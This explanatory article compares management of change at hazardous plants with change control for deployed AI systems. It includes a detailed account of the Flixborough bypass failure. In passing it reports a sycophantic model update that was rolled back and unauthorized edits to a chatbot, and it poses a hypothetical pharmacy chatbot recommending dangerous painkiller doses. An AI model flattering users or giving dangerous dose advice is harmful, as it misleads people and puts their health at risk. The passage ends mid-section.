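# Emergency, temporary and unauthorized changes to hazardous plants and deployed AI systems

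## What makes a change temporary, emergency or unauthorized

Companies that run refineries, chemical works and nuclear power stations keep changing them long after start-up. They swap pumps, raise temperatures, rewrite instructions and reorganize shifts. Companies that offer AI models to the public also keep changing their software. A company that runs a hazardous plant normally handles each change through management of change, a written procedure for reviewing, approving, recording and closing it out.

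A temporary change is meant to be removed or replaced by a stated time. An emergency change is made before the normal review is complete, because someone judges that waiting would be more dangerous. An unauthorized change is made without the approval that the organization's own rules require. The bypass pipe that failed at the Flixborough chemical works in England in 1974 was a temporary change. In 2025, the company xAI blamed unauthorized edits for some of the behavior of its chatbot Grok. A single change can be all three, because the terms describe how long it is meant to last, whether it was made before the review was complete, and whether it had the required approval.

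### The design basis and the steps of a normal change

On a plant, a reviewer compares a change with the design basis. The US Department of Energy's *Design Basis* defines this as the functions that a part of the facility must perform and the values, or ranges of values, that its designers chose as the bounds of the design. Some values come from accepted engineering practice, and others come from analysis of an accident during which the part must still do its job. The nuclear regulation quoted in *Guidance and Examples for Identifying 10 CFR 50.2 Design Bases* (2000), a manual from NEI, the US nuclear industry's trade body, has almost the same wording. For example, the function of a relief valve on a pressure vessel is to let gas out before the vessel bursts, and its values would include the pressure at which it opens and the flow it can pass.

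Chemical plants keep much the same information under another name. *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a rule from the US workplace-safety regulator OSHA, requires employers to record the process chemistry, the largest intended inventory, the materials of construction, the design basis of the relief system, and safe upper and lower limits for variables such as temperature and pressure. These limits reflect what the equipment can bear. The *CCPS Process Safety Glossary*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), treats limits that only protect product quality separately. Operators may adjust the plant freely within the established limits, but OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* call for review and approval of anything outside them through management of change.

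*Management of Change* (2011), a course from the US national laboratory Sandia, teaches the CCPS definitions and includes an exercise that illustrates the steps. In the exercise, a plant makes a chemical by a reaction that gives off heat, and the plant chemist thinks a new catalyst would raise the yield by 5%.

The chemist starts with a proposal form that describes the change, its type, its technical basis and any time limit. In Sandia's flowchart, anyone may submit one. *Management of Change* (2017), which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre wrote for inspectors of hazardous sites, also recommends letting any staff member start the process.

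The technical basis is the engineering argument that the change will work. Here it might be laboratory results and a reason to think they will hold in a full-size reactor.

The next step is the hazard review, in which a team looks for other effects the catalyst might have. A faster reaction releases heat faster, possibly faster than the cooling system can remove it. For a minor and well-understood change, OSHA's guidelines accept a checklist and one authorized reviewer, while a complex change may need a formal hazard evaluation and approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments. A change can also cause problems far from where it was made, so HSE's *Plant modification / Change procedures*, guidance from the British safety regulator, asks companies to consider every part of the plant. ABS Group's *Change Control Issue*, a consultancy's teaching page, gives the example of a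 site that kept adding oil coolers without checking the cooling system they shared, which was overloaded on the first hot day.

Approving a change is a separate decision from proposing it. AIChE's *Introduction to Management of Change* describes a process in which the reviewers are normally independent of the proposer, so a chemist who wants a catalyst does not decide whether it is safe. The review can authorize, amend or reject the change, and someone outside the review team often gives final approval.

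OSHA's rule requires a pre-startup safety review before a modified process starts if the modification is big enough to change the written safety information. The reviewer confirms that the construction matches the approved design, that adequate procedures exist, and that everyone who will run the process has been trained.

Close-out is mostly paperwork, and people are tempted to put it off. Staff update drawings, limits and operating procedures, finish any remaining actions and close the file. If the change was temporary, they must first return the plant to its previous state. OSHA's *Management of Change System Guidelines*, a checklist drawn from a CCPS handbook, allows hand-marked drawings temporarily but suggests a time limit, such as 90 days, for updating the formal records.

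### Replacement in kind

A large site does so much maintenance that a change procedure covering all of it would soon break down, as the insurer AXA XL points out. Sites usually screen out routine work by exempting replacement in kind, which OSHA's rule defines as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". For example, a fitter can replace a worn gasket with a new one of the same specification without a review.

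The CCPS version that Sandia teaches adds a condition. A part that differs from the old one in a way the specification allows qualifies only if it does not harm the function or safety of the item or anything associated with it. Procedures, staff and organization may have no written specification, in which case the reviewer has to work out what the old arrangement was for.

Sandia asks its students whether a gear pump with the same motor, flow capacity and materials as the old piston pump is a replacement in kind. The definition alone doesn't settle the question. If the specification lists only motor, flow and materials, the gear pump qualifies. But if the designers wanted a piston pump for a reason that nobody wrote down, the gear pump shouldn't qualify, and a reviewer who reads only the specification will miss that. AXA XL likewise asks for knowledge of "unstated but related factors" as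 well as of the specification.

In another of ABS Group's examples, a crew replaced a failed gate valve with a ball valve during an overnight emergency and skipped the change assessment to save time. Peroxide trapped inside the ball later decomposed and the valve ruptured. Both types of valve shut off a pipe, so the swap presumably looked harmless.

### What people can change in a deployed AI system

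A deployed AI system has at least five parts that someone can change separately. These parts differ considerably in who has access to them and how quickly a change takes effect.

The model weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model turns a text into a reply. Only the developer, or someone running a copy of a model with public weights, can change them. Producing new weights is slow because it requires more training. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's outline of the process, in which the company takes a pre-trained model and first fine-tunes it on ideal responses. He notes that the version of GPT-4o behind ChatGPT had gone through five major updates.

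Delivery is much quicker. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released one such update on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it on April 28. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* says the withdrawal took 24 hours. ChatGPT users received the new weights under the old model name. Businesses that connect their software to a model through a programming interface (API) often have more warning. In Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a new model has its own identifier, so a program that names the older model generally keeps using it until someone edits the program or Anthropic retires the model.

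The system prompt is ordinary text that gives the model the operator's standing instructions for every conversation. A developer's staff write it for the developer's own apps, and a business that builds on the API writes its own. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company periodically updates the prompt in its Claude apps, and those updates do not reach API customers. The apps load the prompt at the start of every conversation, so an edit can reach everyone who opens a new chat, and the model needs no further training.

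A safety classifier is a separate model or rule that checks inputs or outputs and blocks some of them. The developer's staff normally control it, though a business can add its own. Retraining a classifier takes time, but its blocking threshold is often a number in a settings file. Anyone who can edit that number can loosen the filter for all users about as quickly as they could edit a prompt.

Tools and permissions determine what the model can do besides write, such as search the web, run code or read a mailbox. The developer builds many of the tools, but the customer often decides who gets them, so the person with authority over tools and permissions may never have worked for the developer. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) describe a control that lets a business customer's administrators choose which connectors (links to outside services), and which individual tools on each connector,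 a given role in the company may use. A change to these permissions can take effect as soon as the system next checks them.

The last layer is the serving code and its settings, the software between the user and the model. Engineers at the company that runs the service edit it, and their edits arrive with the next software release, or sooner for settings on the company's own servers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, shows how much this layer matters. On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, its programming assistant, to cut delays. On March 26 it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, and the model became forgetful. On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt to make answers shorter, and coding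 quality fell. Anthropic had undone or fixed all three changes by April 20.

None of those three edits changed the weights, yet users complained that the product had got worse. A company that reviewed only new models would not have reviewed any of them. Plant engineers faced this problem earlier and responded by defining change broadly. *Examples of Changes that Should Be Considered for Inclusion in the Scope*, training material funded by an OSHA grant, includes changes to computerized controls and staffing, as well as running the process with a safety system out of service. It ends with a catch-all for anything that "feels" like a change and fits no other category.

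### Three questions about any change

CCPS, as quoted by Sandia, defines a temporary change as one for a "short, predetermined, finite period". The end date must be set in advance, so a change that somebody makes "for now", with no date, is a permanent change. How long a change will last doesn't determine how much review it needs. Sandia teaches that a temporary change needs the same documentation, review and authorization as a permanent one, and the Joint Research Centre warns that its potential hazard may be just as great or greater.

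A change that went through the normal review first is not an emergency change, however urgent it felt. A change made before that review is an emergency change only if the reason for not waiting was serious enough. CCPS accepts situations in which the time needed for the normal procedure could lead to an unacceptable safety hazard, a significant environmental or security incident, or "an extreme economic loss". The fertilizer company Mosaic has a similar list in its *Appendix A Definitions* (2024), which includes damage to equipment and severe economic impact. The economic criterion is easy to stretch, because almost any stoppage costs money and a manager under pressure can persuade himself that the loss is extreme. It seems better to reserve the word "emergency" for cases where waiting is the more dangerous choice, and to exclude changes rushed through only to save money.

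A change is unauthorized if nobody with the authority to approve it did so. The organization's own rules must give the approver authority over that kind of change, and the approval must follow the route those rules set. Access to a system does not confer this authority. An engineer may have the password to a live system (a plant in operation, or software that is serving users) and still have no right to alter it alone.

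The table covers variations on a valve swap like the one in ABS Group's example. In that example, the new valve is a different type from the old one, so it is not a replacement in kind.

| What happens | How long should it last? | Normal review first? | Approval from someone with authority? | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The crew fits the valve at a planned shutdown | Permanently | Yes | Yes | None of the three |
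| The crew fits it while the right valve is on order | Six weeks | Yes | Yes | Temporary |
| The crew fits it at night to stop a dangerous leak, after phoning the plant manager | Until Sunday | No, the leak is growing | Yes | Temporary and emergency |
| The same, but the crew phones nobody | Until Sunday | No, the leak is growing | No | Temporary, emergency and unauthorized |
| A fitter uses it because it was on the shelf | Permanently | No, and nothing was urgent | No | Unauthorized |

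### One prompt edit, with the facts varied

Suppose a pharmacy chain's chatbot starts recommending dangerous doses of a painkiller at two in the morning. The engineer on call adds a line to the system prompt telling the model to refuse questions about doses and refer people to a pharmacist. Company rules require tests and the safety lead's approval before a prompt edit. But if waiting would be dangerous, the duty manager may approve an edit by phone, and the tests follow the next day.

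Suppose the engineer phones the duty manager, who agrees that the line should go in at once and come out on Friday, when a proper correction is due. The edit is both a temporary change and an emergency change. It is authorized, because the rules give the duty manager this power. If they agree instead that the line should stay permanently, the edit is only an emergency change.

If the engineer makes the same edit, with the same Friday date, but phones nobody, the change is temporary, emergency and unauthorized. It may still have been the right thing to do if the manager was unreachable and people were about to follow the advice, because "unauthorized" means only that nobody with the authority to do so approved the edit. A company that dislikes this result can write a different rule. For example, it could let the on-call engineer add refusals alone at night, which would make the same edit authorized.

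Suppose next that the chatbot's answers are merely long-winded, and the engineer phones the manager, who approves a line that shortens them. The edit is unauthorized despite that approval, because the manager can approve changes by phone only in an emergency, and nobody was in danger. People would probably get this case wrong most often, since to the engineer it looks just like the first one.

The time of day when a change is made does not determine whether it is temporary, emergency or unauthorized. Suppose an engineer writes a one-line change on Monday, runs the tests, gets the safety lead's approval for a permanent edit, and waits until two in the morning to apply it because few customers are awake then. None of the three labels applies, because the change is permanent, planned and approved.

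The labels can also change after the edit is made. If the line is still there on Saturday and nobody has extended the approval, the authorized temporary change has become an unauthorized one. If the safety lead reviews the edit that the engineer made without phoning anyone, runs the tests and decides to keep it, the line is authorized from then on, though the record should still show that it went in without authorization.

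## The temporary bypass pipe at Flixborough

The Flixborough works stood beside the River Trent in north Lincolnshire and made caprolactam, the raw material for a type of nylon. Its operator, Nypro (UK) Limited, belonged to Dutch State Mines and Britain's National Coal Board. In March 1974 Nypro's staff removed a cracked reactor and bridged the gap with a pipe. On Saturday 1 June the pipe gave way, and the vapor that escaped exploded at about 4.53 in the afternoon. The explosion killed 28 people on the site and injured another 36 there. Beyond the site, it damaged 1,821 houses and 167 shops and factories. The toll would have been much higher on a weekday, because the blast also destroyed the main office block, which was empty that Saturday.

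The government appointed a Court of Inquiry, which heard 173 witnesses over 70 days. Its report, *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), is still the main record of what happened.

### A crack, a meeting and a vacant post

The part of the works that failed blew air through cyclohexane, a liquid that behaves much like gasoline, to turn it into ingredients for caprolactam. Six reactors stood in a row, each 14 inches lower than the one before, so the liquid flowed down the line by gravity. The liquid was at 155°C and a pressure of 8.8 kilograms per square centimeter (1 kg/cm² is roughly atmospheric pressure). Because cyclohexane boils at about 80°C in the open air, much of the liquid from a large leak would turn to vapor almost at once. Short pipes, 28 inches in diameter, connected the reactors. Each pipe contained a bellows, a sleeve of thin folded steel that opens and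 closes like a concertina as the metal around it heats and cools.

On the evening of 27 March, staff saw cyclohexane leaking from Reactor 5 and shut the plant down. By morning they had found a crack about six feet long in the reactor's outer steel. Metallurgists later traced it to nitrates in cooling water, which staff had sprayed on the plant in the past to dilute small leaks. Nobody yet knew the cause when the managers met on 28 March to decide what to do.

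The general works manager, two plant managers, the area engineer Mr. Blackman, an engineer from Dutch State Mines and, for part of the time, the services engineer attended the meeting. They decided to remove Reactor 5, connect Reactor 4 to Reactor 6 with a bypass, and run the process on the remaining five reactors. The Court could not establish who first suggested this. Only Blackman was seriously worried about restarting before anyone knew why Reactor 5 had cracked or had inspected the others. Everyone saw the bypass as routine plumbing, and nobody noticed that the two openings were at different heights. They mostly discussed how to restart production as quickly as possible. The Court accepted that no one had knowingly put the workforce at risk, but it had no doubt that the wish to restart had made them overlook the dangers. In *Flixborough 50 Years On*, an article for chemical engineers,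 Mundy writes that companies still make the mistake made here of settling on one solution before anyone has studied the problem and the alternatives.

Nypro had no works engineer, who would have been the person best placed to object. The last one, a chartered mechanical engineer, had left early in the year. The services engineer, whose background was electrical, was coordinating the department, and the Court thought Nypro should never have asked him to, even briefly. The general works manager and the managing director were both chemical engineers with no mechanical training.

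Nypro knew about this weakness and had told its engineers to call Mr. Hughes, a senior engineer at a Coal Board subsidiary, if they had problems. *Flixborough 50 Years On*, a companion article by Turney, a former technical director of the European Process Safety Centre, reports that nobody contacted Hughes during the work. Hughes told the Court that, if asked, he would have kept the plant shut until staff had inspected the other reactors and found the cause of the crack. That would have taken several days, and the Court believed, but was not certain, that someone would have spotted at least some of the problems with the pipe in that time.

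### How Nypro built the bypass

The openings were 28 inches across, but the largest suitable pipe on the site was 20 inches. The engineers calculated that it would carry the flow and that, as a straight pipe, it would hold the pressure. But the openings were at different heights, so the workshop welded three lengths into a dog-leg with angled (mitre) joints at the two bends. The fitters then bolted the dog-leg between the two bellows that had stood on either side of Reactor 5.

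According to the Department of Employment report, the only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. Nobody calculated what the bends would do to the pipe or the bellows. Nobody consulted the relevant British Standard or the bellows manufacturer's guide, which warned clearly, with diagrams, against putting two bellows out of line in the same pipe without adequate support. The Court found that the dimensions were accurate and the welding was good, and it did not blame the men who made and fitted the pipe.

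Four scaffold poles supported the assembly during fitting so that its weight would not strain the bellows. They were probably adequate for that, but nothing held the pipe down or stopped it from moving sideways once it was under pressure. Blackman had given his assistant a sketch of proper supports, bolted to the ends of the pipe and fixed firmly to the reactor's base. Nobody installed them, and Blackman did not insist. The Court attributed his lapse to overwork, his worry about the crack and the difficult job of lifting out the reactor. Mundy thinks a modern change procedure might have caught the omission, since a reviewer could have required the supports to be installed before start-up.

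The workshop had finished the pipe by the evening of 29 March. The plant was running again by 4 a.m. on 1 April, a little over four days after the leak.

### Why the pipe was unstable

Pressure inside an ordinary pipe pushes its two ends apart, and the stiff metal wall holds them together. A bellows can't hold its ends together because it is made to stretch and compress easily. The pressure therefore pushes outward on whatever is attached at each end, and something solid has to resist that force.

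In an appendix to the Department of Employment report, the Court wrote this thrust as *PA*, where *P* is the pressure in the bellows and *A* is their effective cross-sectional area. At working pressure, the thrust was about 38 tonnes, roughly the weight of a fully loaded articulated truck.

With the reactor gone, the pipe took this thrust at both ends. The bellows at Reactors 4 and 6 pushed it in opposite directions, each towards the other reactor. The two thrusts acted along parallel lines, one higher than the other, so they tended to turn the pipe as well as squeeze it. Two people turn a revolving door in the same way when they push opposite ways on opposite sides.

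The Court called the distance between the two lines 2*e*, which makes the turning moment *PA* × 2*e*. With no proper supports, the bellows themselves had to resist the turning, by pushing sideways on the ends of the pipe. Call this sideways force, or shear force, *F*, and the distance between the centers of the bellows 2*L*. The resisting moment is then *F* × 2*L*. For the pipe to stay still, the two moments must be equal:

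*F* × 2*L* = *PA* × 2*e*, and so *F* = *PAe*/*L*.

At Flixborough *F* was about 2.8 tonnes, only about a fourteenth of the thrust, because the offset was small compared with the distance between the bellows. But in normal service bellows should carry no shear force. The same forces also bent the pipe, most severely at the mitre joints.

A bellows under too much shear becomes unstable, much as a long spring suddenly bows sideways when compressed. Engineers call this "squirm". Some of the folds pull open, one end shifts sideways, and the bellows never returns to its original shape.

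The Court commissioned tests to find out when this would happen. The government's Safety in Mines Research Establishment fitted a replica pipe between Reactors 2 and 4 on the ruined site. At 160°C and 9.8 kg/cm², both bellows squirmed almost together, but they remained gas-tight, and the first burst only at 14.6 kg/cm². In tests at Nottingham, a squirmed bellows did not develop even a small crack below 14.5 kg/cm². In tests at Bretby, the pipe itself buckled at 18.5 kg/cm² when cold. It would have buckled at a lower pressure when hot, though probably still above 11 kg/cm², the pressure at which the plant's safety valves opened.

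The investigators were puzzled because the assembly could distort badly at a pressure the plant might reach, but it had not broken at such a pressure in any of the tests.

David Newland, an engineering professor at Sheffield, proposed an answer based on energy. When the lower bellows squirms, the space inside it grows, and vapor from the reactors pushes into that space and sets the pipe swinging. The upper bellows then squirms too. If the pipe is moving slowly, it stops there, bent but intact, but if it is moving fast enough, its momentum folds it at the lower mitre joint, which acts as a hinge. The folding stretches both bellows, more vapor pushes in, and the two ends of the pipe fly towards each other at about 40 miles an hour, tearing the bellows apart. The Court called this jack-knifing, and investigators had found the real pipe folded this way beneath the gap.

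Newland's analysis also explained why the replica had survived. Its bellows were softer than average, and soft bellows are safer than stiff ones in this position because they squirm at a lower pressure, when the vapor can transfer less energy to the pipe. The replica also held a limited volume of gas, so its pressure dropped as the bellows distorted. In the running plant, the pressure would have stayed nearly constant. Every party at the inquiry accepted Newland's conclusions.

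### What the leak test proved

Before the restart, Nypro's staff filled the system with nitrogen, first to 4 kg/cm² and then, after repairing a leak, to 9 kg/cm². They found no more leaks. The table compares this test with the other pressures in the case. Newland estimated the table's pressures for squirm and jack-knifing at 150°C, and said he would not be surprised if either happened at slightly lower pressures.

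| Pressure (kg/cm² above atmospheric) | What happens or happened at this pressure |
|---|---|
| 8.8 | Normal operation |
| 9.0 | Nypro's leak test, before the plant was heated |
| 9.1 to 9.2 | Highest pressure on the morning of 1 June |
| 8.8 to 10.3 | The bellows squirm (the stiffer they are, the higher the pressure) |
| 9.3 | Low probability that jack-knifing follows squirm |
| 9.9 | Even chance that jack-knifing follows squirm |
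| 10.6 | High probability that jack-knifing follows squirm |
| 11.0 | The safety valves open |

The test went only 0.2 kg/cm² above normal working pressure, so it showed little more than that the joints were tight. The pressure in the plant could rise to 11 kg/cm² before the safety valves opened, and nobody had tested the bypass between 9 and 11 kg/cm². Nearly all of Newland's estimates fall in that range. The test also took place before the plant was heated, and steel is weaker when hot.

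The British Standard specified a strength test with water, at no less than 1.3 times the design pressure. Water is safer than a gas because it hardly compresses, so a pipe that bursts during the test releases little energy. If the bypass had burst under nitrogen, it might have killed someone. The Court thought a test to the standard would almost certainly have broken the assembly and so prevented the disaster.

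That may be slightly too confident, because the standard did not make clear what "design pressure" meant. The test would have been at about 11.4 kg/cm² if it meant working pressure, or at 14.3, the figure Turney gives, if it meant the safety-valve setting. The bellows at Nottingham squirmed at between 11.2 and 11.6 kg/cm² when cold, so a test at 11.4 might not have made them squirm, but one at 14.3 almost certainly would have. The Court asked for clearer wording and a test pressure always above the safety-valve pressure.

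Two months of trouble-free running must have seemed like better evidence than any test. People often glanced at the bypass, and one witness noticed that it seemed to lift slightly off its supports under pressure, but nobody thought anything was wrong. The experiments gave little sign that it was wearing out, since repeatedly applying the same pressure did not further distort the bellows, or the pipe until it buckled. The bypass probably held through April and May because conditions were never severe enough to break it.

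### The last start-up

On 29 May the operators shut the plant down to repair a leak elsewhere. They began heating it again in the early hours of 1 June. During a start-up they put in some nitrogen, closed the valves that let gas out, and heated the cyclohexane, which raised the pressure further. If the pressure went too high, they opened the valves to vent some gas.

That morning the pressure reached 9.1 or 9.2 kg/cm² before the operators vented. The Department of Employment report treats this as perfectly proper, since the safety valves were set well above that pressure. But nitrogen was short, which gave the operators a reason to vent as little as possible, and the plant still had to heat up further. The pressure would therefore probably climb to the same level again in the afternoon with Reactors 4 and 6 hotter, a combination the bypass had never had to withstand.

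Nobody knows whether this is what happened. The explosion killed all 18 people in the control room and destroyed the records. By Newland's figures, squirm followed by jack-knifing was possible but improbable at 9.2 kg/cm² and 155°C. The Court acknowledged the low probability but accepted the explanation because the only alternative before it was far less likely. It said that a more probable cause would readily displace this one.

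### The 8-inch pipe

Dr. Cox, whose firm was advising Nypro, and Dr. Gugan, a consultant working for Nypro's insurers, argued instead that an 8-inch pipe behind the reactors had broken first and caused a small explosion, which then broke the bypass. Investigators had found a 50-inch split in the 8-inch pipe. Everyone agreed that the main vapor cloud had come from the bypass, because the split could not have released nearly enough vapor. But the bypass was already close to its limit in normal operation, and a small explosion nearby might have been enough to break it.

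Their explanation began with two loose bolts on a valve in the 8-inch pipe. Cyclohexane leaked slowly past the valve into the insulation, where tarry residues built up, heated themselves and set fire to the escaping vapor. A jet of flame from the insulation softened a bend in the pipe, which split open. Vapor from the split exploded above the bypass, and the blast knocked the bypass down. Late in the hearings, Cox came to prefer a different account of how the sequence began, in which a gasket failed suddenly and static electricity lit the vapor.

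The Court agreed that the bolts had probably been loose. It found almost everything after that hard to believe:

- The slow leak would have had to last at least a month on a plant where everyone was alert for leaks of cyclohexane, which has a distinctive smell.
- A researcher from Dutch State Mines could not get the residues to heat themselves below 215°C, and the pipe ran at 155°C. The Court accepted that his experiments could not reproduce plant conditions exactly.
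- On Gugan's own figures, the flame would have given off enough heat for 600 small houses. It would have had to do so without melting the aluminum box around the valve, which directed the flame, and without setting off a sprinkler sensor close by that responded at 68°C. Under questioning, Gugan agreed that the sensor would most likely have gone off.
- To split the bend in the 20 minutes or so before somebody noticed, the flame had to heat the steel to at least 925°C. Gugan did not see how it could get beyond 900°C.

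The explanation needed nearly all of these things to happen, one after another. The Court compared this to balancing ten billiard balls on top of each other. Also, no witness had reliably seen or heard both an earlier explosion and the collapse of the bypass. Two metallurgists advising Nypro itself thought the most direct reading of the damage was that the 8-inch pipe had split after at least several minutes of intense heat during the disaster, though they would not rule out other readings.

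The rejection seems sound, but HSE's case summary, *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, still lists a fire on the 8-inch pipe as a possible cause of the rupture. It gives no reason for departing from the Court's conclusion.

### Water in the reactors

The more serious challenge involved a cause that neither side had argued at the inquiry. According to Turney, Ralph King, an industrial chemist, suggested after the report came out that water had mixed with the hot cyclohexane, boiled and caused a sudden jump in pressure. Late in 1973, during a miners' overtime ban, Nypro had switched off the reactor stirrers to save power and left them off. Without stirring, water could presumably collect as a separate layer until something disturbed it.

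HSE later funded experiments on the idea. Tim Snee, at the Health and Safety Laboratory, reported in 2001 that mixing water with hot cyclohexane under conditions like those of a start-up caused a sudden pressure rise of almost 4 bar, or about 4 kg/cm². From normal working pressure, that would take the plant to nearly 13 kg/cm², well above the level at which Newland thought jack-knifing highly probable.

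The water theory therefore explains why the bypass failed on that particular afternoon, which the Court's account leaves partly to chance. But the experiments show only that such a jump could have happened. The pressure record that might have settled the matter burned with the control room, and Turney thinks it highly unlikely that anyone will now improve on the Court's conclusions.

The two accounts disagree much less about the bypass itself than about what made it fail. King thought a properly designed plant would probably have survived the jump in pressure. On either account, then, the plant would probably have survived if the connection between Reactors 4 and 6 had been sound.

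### Approval without review

The general works manager and two plant managers were in the meeting that chose the bypass. The people with authority approved the change, but nobody reviewed it, and Nypro had no management-of-change procedure that could have required a review. The plant was already shut down, so waiting posed no danger. Requiring a senior manager's signature alone would have made no difference, because he would have signed. Nypro lacked somebody who could recognize an engineering problem and had the authority to stop the job.

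In Parliament, the minister who presented the Court's findings described the pipe as "temporarily installed" (Hansard, 1975). However, the Court's account of the meeting mentions no date for removing it. If no date was set, the bypass was not a temporary change in the CCPS sense.

The Court did not ask for such dates in future. In paragraph 209 it recommended that any modification should be "designed, constructed, tested and maintained to the same standards as the ...". It made no exception for equipment that would be in place for only a few weeks.

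This was a sensible response to what had gone wrong. However, a time limit only reduces how long people are exposed to a bad design; it does not improve the design. The bypass was dangerous from the moment it was pressurized, and the Department of Employment report says that disaster could have happened at any time after that. If Nypro had set a three-month limit, the pipe would still have been in place on 1 June, with a month to run. A shorter limit could have saved the 28 people who died, but only if staff had removed the pipe before the conditions that broke it arose.

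The Court also recommended that a competent person inspect and test any pressure system containing hazardous materials after a significant modification and before the system went back into use, and that the water test be compulsory. It asked the government to extend the rules on modifying steam boilers to cover plants like Nypro's. According to Hansard, the minister told the House of Commons that he was "astonished" to learn that no regulations covered such processes, and that the new Health and Safety Commission had ordered work on regulations.

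The Court asked companies to take special care over decisions that would normally fall to someone whose post was vacant. It also wanted senior managers to know each person's workload, and engineers to learn at least the basics of other branches of engineering.

Turney (2014), in *Flixborough*, pointed out that these recommendations do not cover everything a company needs to consider when it changes a plant, such as side effects on relief valves elsewhere. He also doubted that today's procedures would have caught the vacancy. Companies now review planned reorganizations, but a resignation is unplanned and nobody has to fill in a change form for it.

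### ICI's bypass of 1972

A similar job two years earlier is the best reply to the fair objection that all this asks too much of people under pressure to restart a plant. *Must Plant Modifications Lead to Accidents?* (Kletz, 1976), a newsletter for managers and engineers at the chemical company ICI, described how one of the company's plants replaced a damaged vessel with a temporary pipe. Kletz, a safety adviser at ICI, thought the job had been done "impeccably".

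On a Sunday morning in 1972, staff saw vapor coming through the insulation on a large cyclone, a vessel that separated catalyst dust from a flammable vapor at about 400°C. They shut the plant down at once and found a hole three-eighths of an inch long. They then examined the vessel inside and out, along with the connected pipework. The vessel was badly eroded, but the pipework was sound. They did not meet until Wednesday, when they decided to send the vessel for repair and put a temporary bypass in its place.

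The bypass was 36 inches in diameter and 15 feet long, with two bends. The engineering department designed the pipe and its supports in the drawing office that same day, finishing at ten in the evening. The workshops made and installed everything by the following Sunday morning, and the plant was back in full production on Tuesday. The incident took nine days, about twice as long as at Flixborough.

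ICI spent very little of the extra time on design, which took its engineers one long day. It spent about three days finding out what was wrong before choosing a solution, whereas Nypro's managers chose theirs the morning after the leak. If Nypro had spent one more day on the design, with the right engineer, it would still have restarted within a week.

The comparison isn't perfect. The pressure in ICI's plant was only about 0.7 kg/cm², so the thrust across a 36-inch pipe works out at less than 5 tonnes, against 38 at Flixborough. ICI was also a much larger company, with its own drawing office and piping specialists. But Nypro could have telephoned Hughes and consulted the bellows manufacturer's guide. According to Kletz, it did neither because the men who built the pipe "did not know what they did not know".

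Kletz describes a similar mistake at an ICI plant that had to replace a fouled heat exchanger with a straight 20-inch pipe. The exchanger had rested on the floor and supported the larger pipes on either side. Without it, those pipes had to support the new one, which put a sideways thrust on bellows that were not designed to take it. A few days before start-up, a senior engineer looking round the plant questioned the arrangement. No piping expert had checked it, because the plant engineer had thought a check unnecessary for a pipe with no bends.

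The Court believed that the errors at Flixborough were very unlikely to occur together again. The case of ICI's heat exchanger suggests that the Court was too optimistic, at least about engineers recognizing when they need a specialist. Kletz's division later required written authorization for every modification, temporary or permanent.

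## Temporary changes and expiry dates

A temporary change can be dangerous from the start because it is badly designed, as at Flixborough, or it can become dangerous if it stays in place while the plant around it changes. After Flixborough, companies required a proper review of every change to catch bad designs. To keep temporary changes from staying in place too long, each one also needs an expiry date, by which someone must remove it, get it extended after a review, or get it approved as permanent.

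### Kletz's rules at ICI

From February 1975, groups of managers and engineers in ICI's Petrochemicals Division met nearly every week to discuss modifications that had gone wrong. Kletz published the resulting rules in January 1976. A competent manager and engineer, normally the plant's own, had to authorize every modification in writing, "however cheap, temporary or permanent". Before signing, they had to check that the relief valves were still adequate, that the change had not affected any alarm or trip (a device that shuts equipment down automatically), and that no equipment would run beyond its design basis unless someone had checked that it could.

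Kletz wrote, "The word 'temporary' is best avoided. There are only modifications." Like the Flixborough inquiry, he made no exception for short jobs, and he applied the same rules to experiments.

In one of his cases, a start-up team put a temporary filter in the pipe feeding gas to a compressor. The pipe had a trip to stop the compressor if the pressure fell too low, and the team put the filter between the trip and the compressor. When the filter choked, the compressor created a vacuum downstream of the filter, where the trip could not detect it. Air got in and caused a reaction further along the process. Two pipe joints sprang open, and the fire that followed did more than £100,000 of damage and delayed the plant by many months. A removal date would have helped little, because the filter was in the wrong place from the first day.

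Kletz did not ask for end dates. If a site takes his advice literally and makes no distinction between temporary and permanent changes, it has no list of changes to remove. His own newsletter gives an example of how quickly people forget. Investigators could not find out who had made several small modifications, or when. Kletz attributed them to "a mythical E shift" because none of the four shifts, A to D, seemed to have made them.

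### What the regulations require

The American rule on process safety took effect on 26 May 1992. OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), the notice that introduced it, cites disasters such as Bhopal in 1984 and the Phillips 66 explosion in 1989, and lists Flixborough among the accidents that led to European legislation.

OSHA's rule requires a company's procedures to address five matters before any change: its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any modifications to operating procedures, the "necessary time period for the change", and who must authorize it. The rule does not specify a number of days, and its paragraph on management of change does not use the word "temporary". An employer could arguably comply by writing "until the new valve arrives" on the form and never reviewing it again.

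OSHA goes further in the rule's Appendix C, which employers do not have to follow. It warns that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes, and it asks employers to set and monitor time limits because these changes otherwise "may tend to become permanent". It also expects employers to use the change procedure to return equipment to its original or designed condition when a temporary change ends. The appendix lists revisions to computer programs among the changes that the procedure should cover.

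A temporary change may run past its time limit without anyone noticing quickly. The rule requires a compliance audit at least every three years, so a change approved for six months could overrun by two years or more before an auditor saw it. According to ISHN's *Managing process changes*, OSHA lists failure to document time limits for temporary changes as a common area of non-compliance. The article promotes software for managing changes, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

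Since 27 December 2024, Washington State has had a more specific clause. An employer's change procedure must include "provisions for temporary repairs, including temporary pipe repairs", and the employer must document the time period before making the change. The clause seems aimed at crews that might treat clamping a leaking pipe as maintenance and never open a change form. It doesn't set a number of days either.

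### How an expiry date works

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes the process more fully for inspectors. In the earlier example, the crew uses the wrong type of valve for six weeks while the right one is on order.

First, a temporary change needs an owner. The Joint Research Centre asks for a named person who knows enough to monitor the work. If the owner leaves the company, someone else has to take over responsibility for the expiry date as well as the records.

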